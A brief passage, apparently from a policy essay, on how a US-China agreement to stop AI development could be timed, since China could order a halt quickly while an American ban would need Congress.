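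The two countries could therefore start at different times. Within days of a summit, China could order its developers to stop, while an American president might have to wait months for Congress. China would have reason to delay its order until the American ban became law, and negotiators could write that condition into the agreement.
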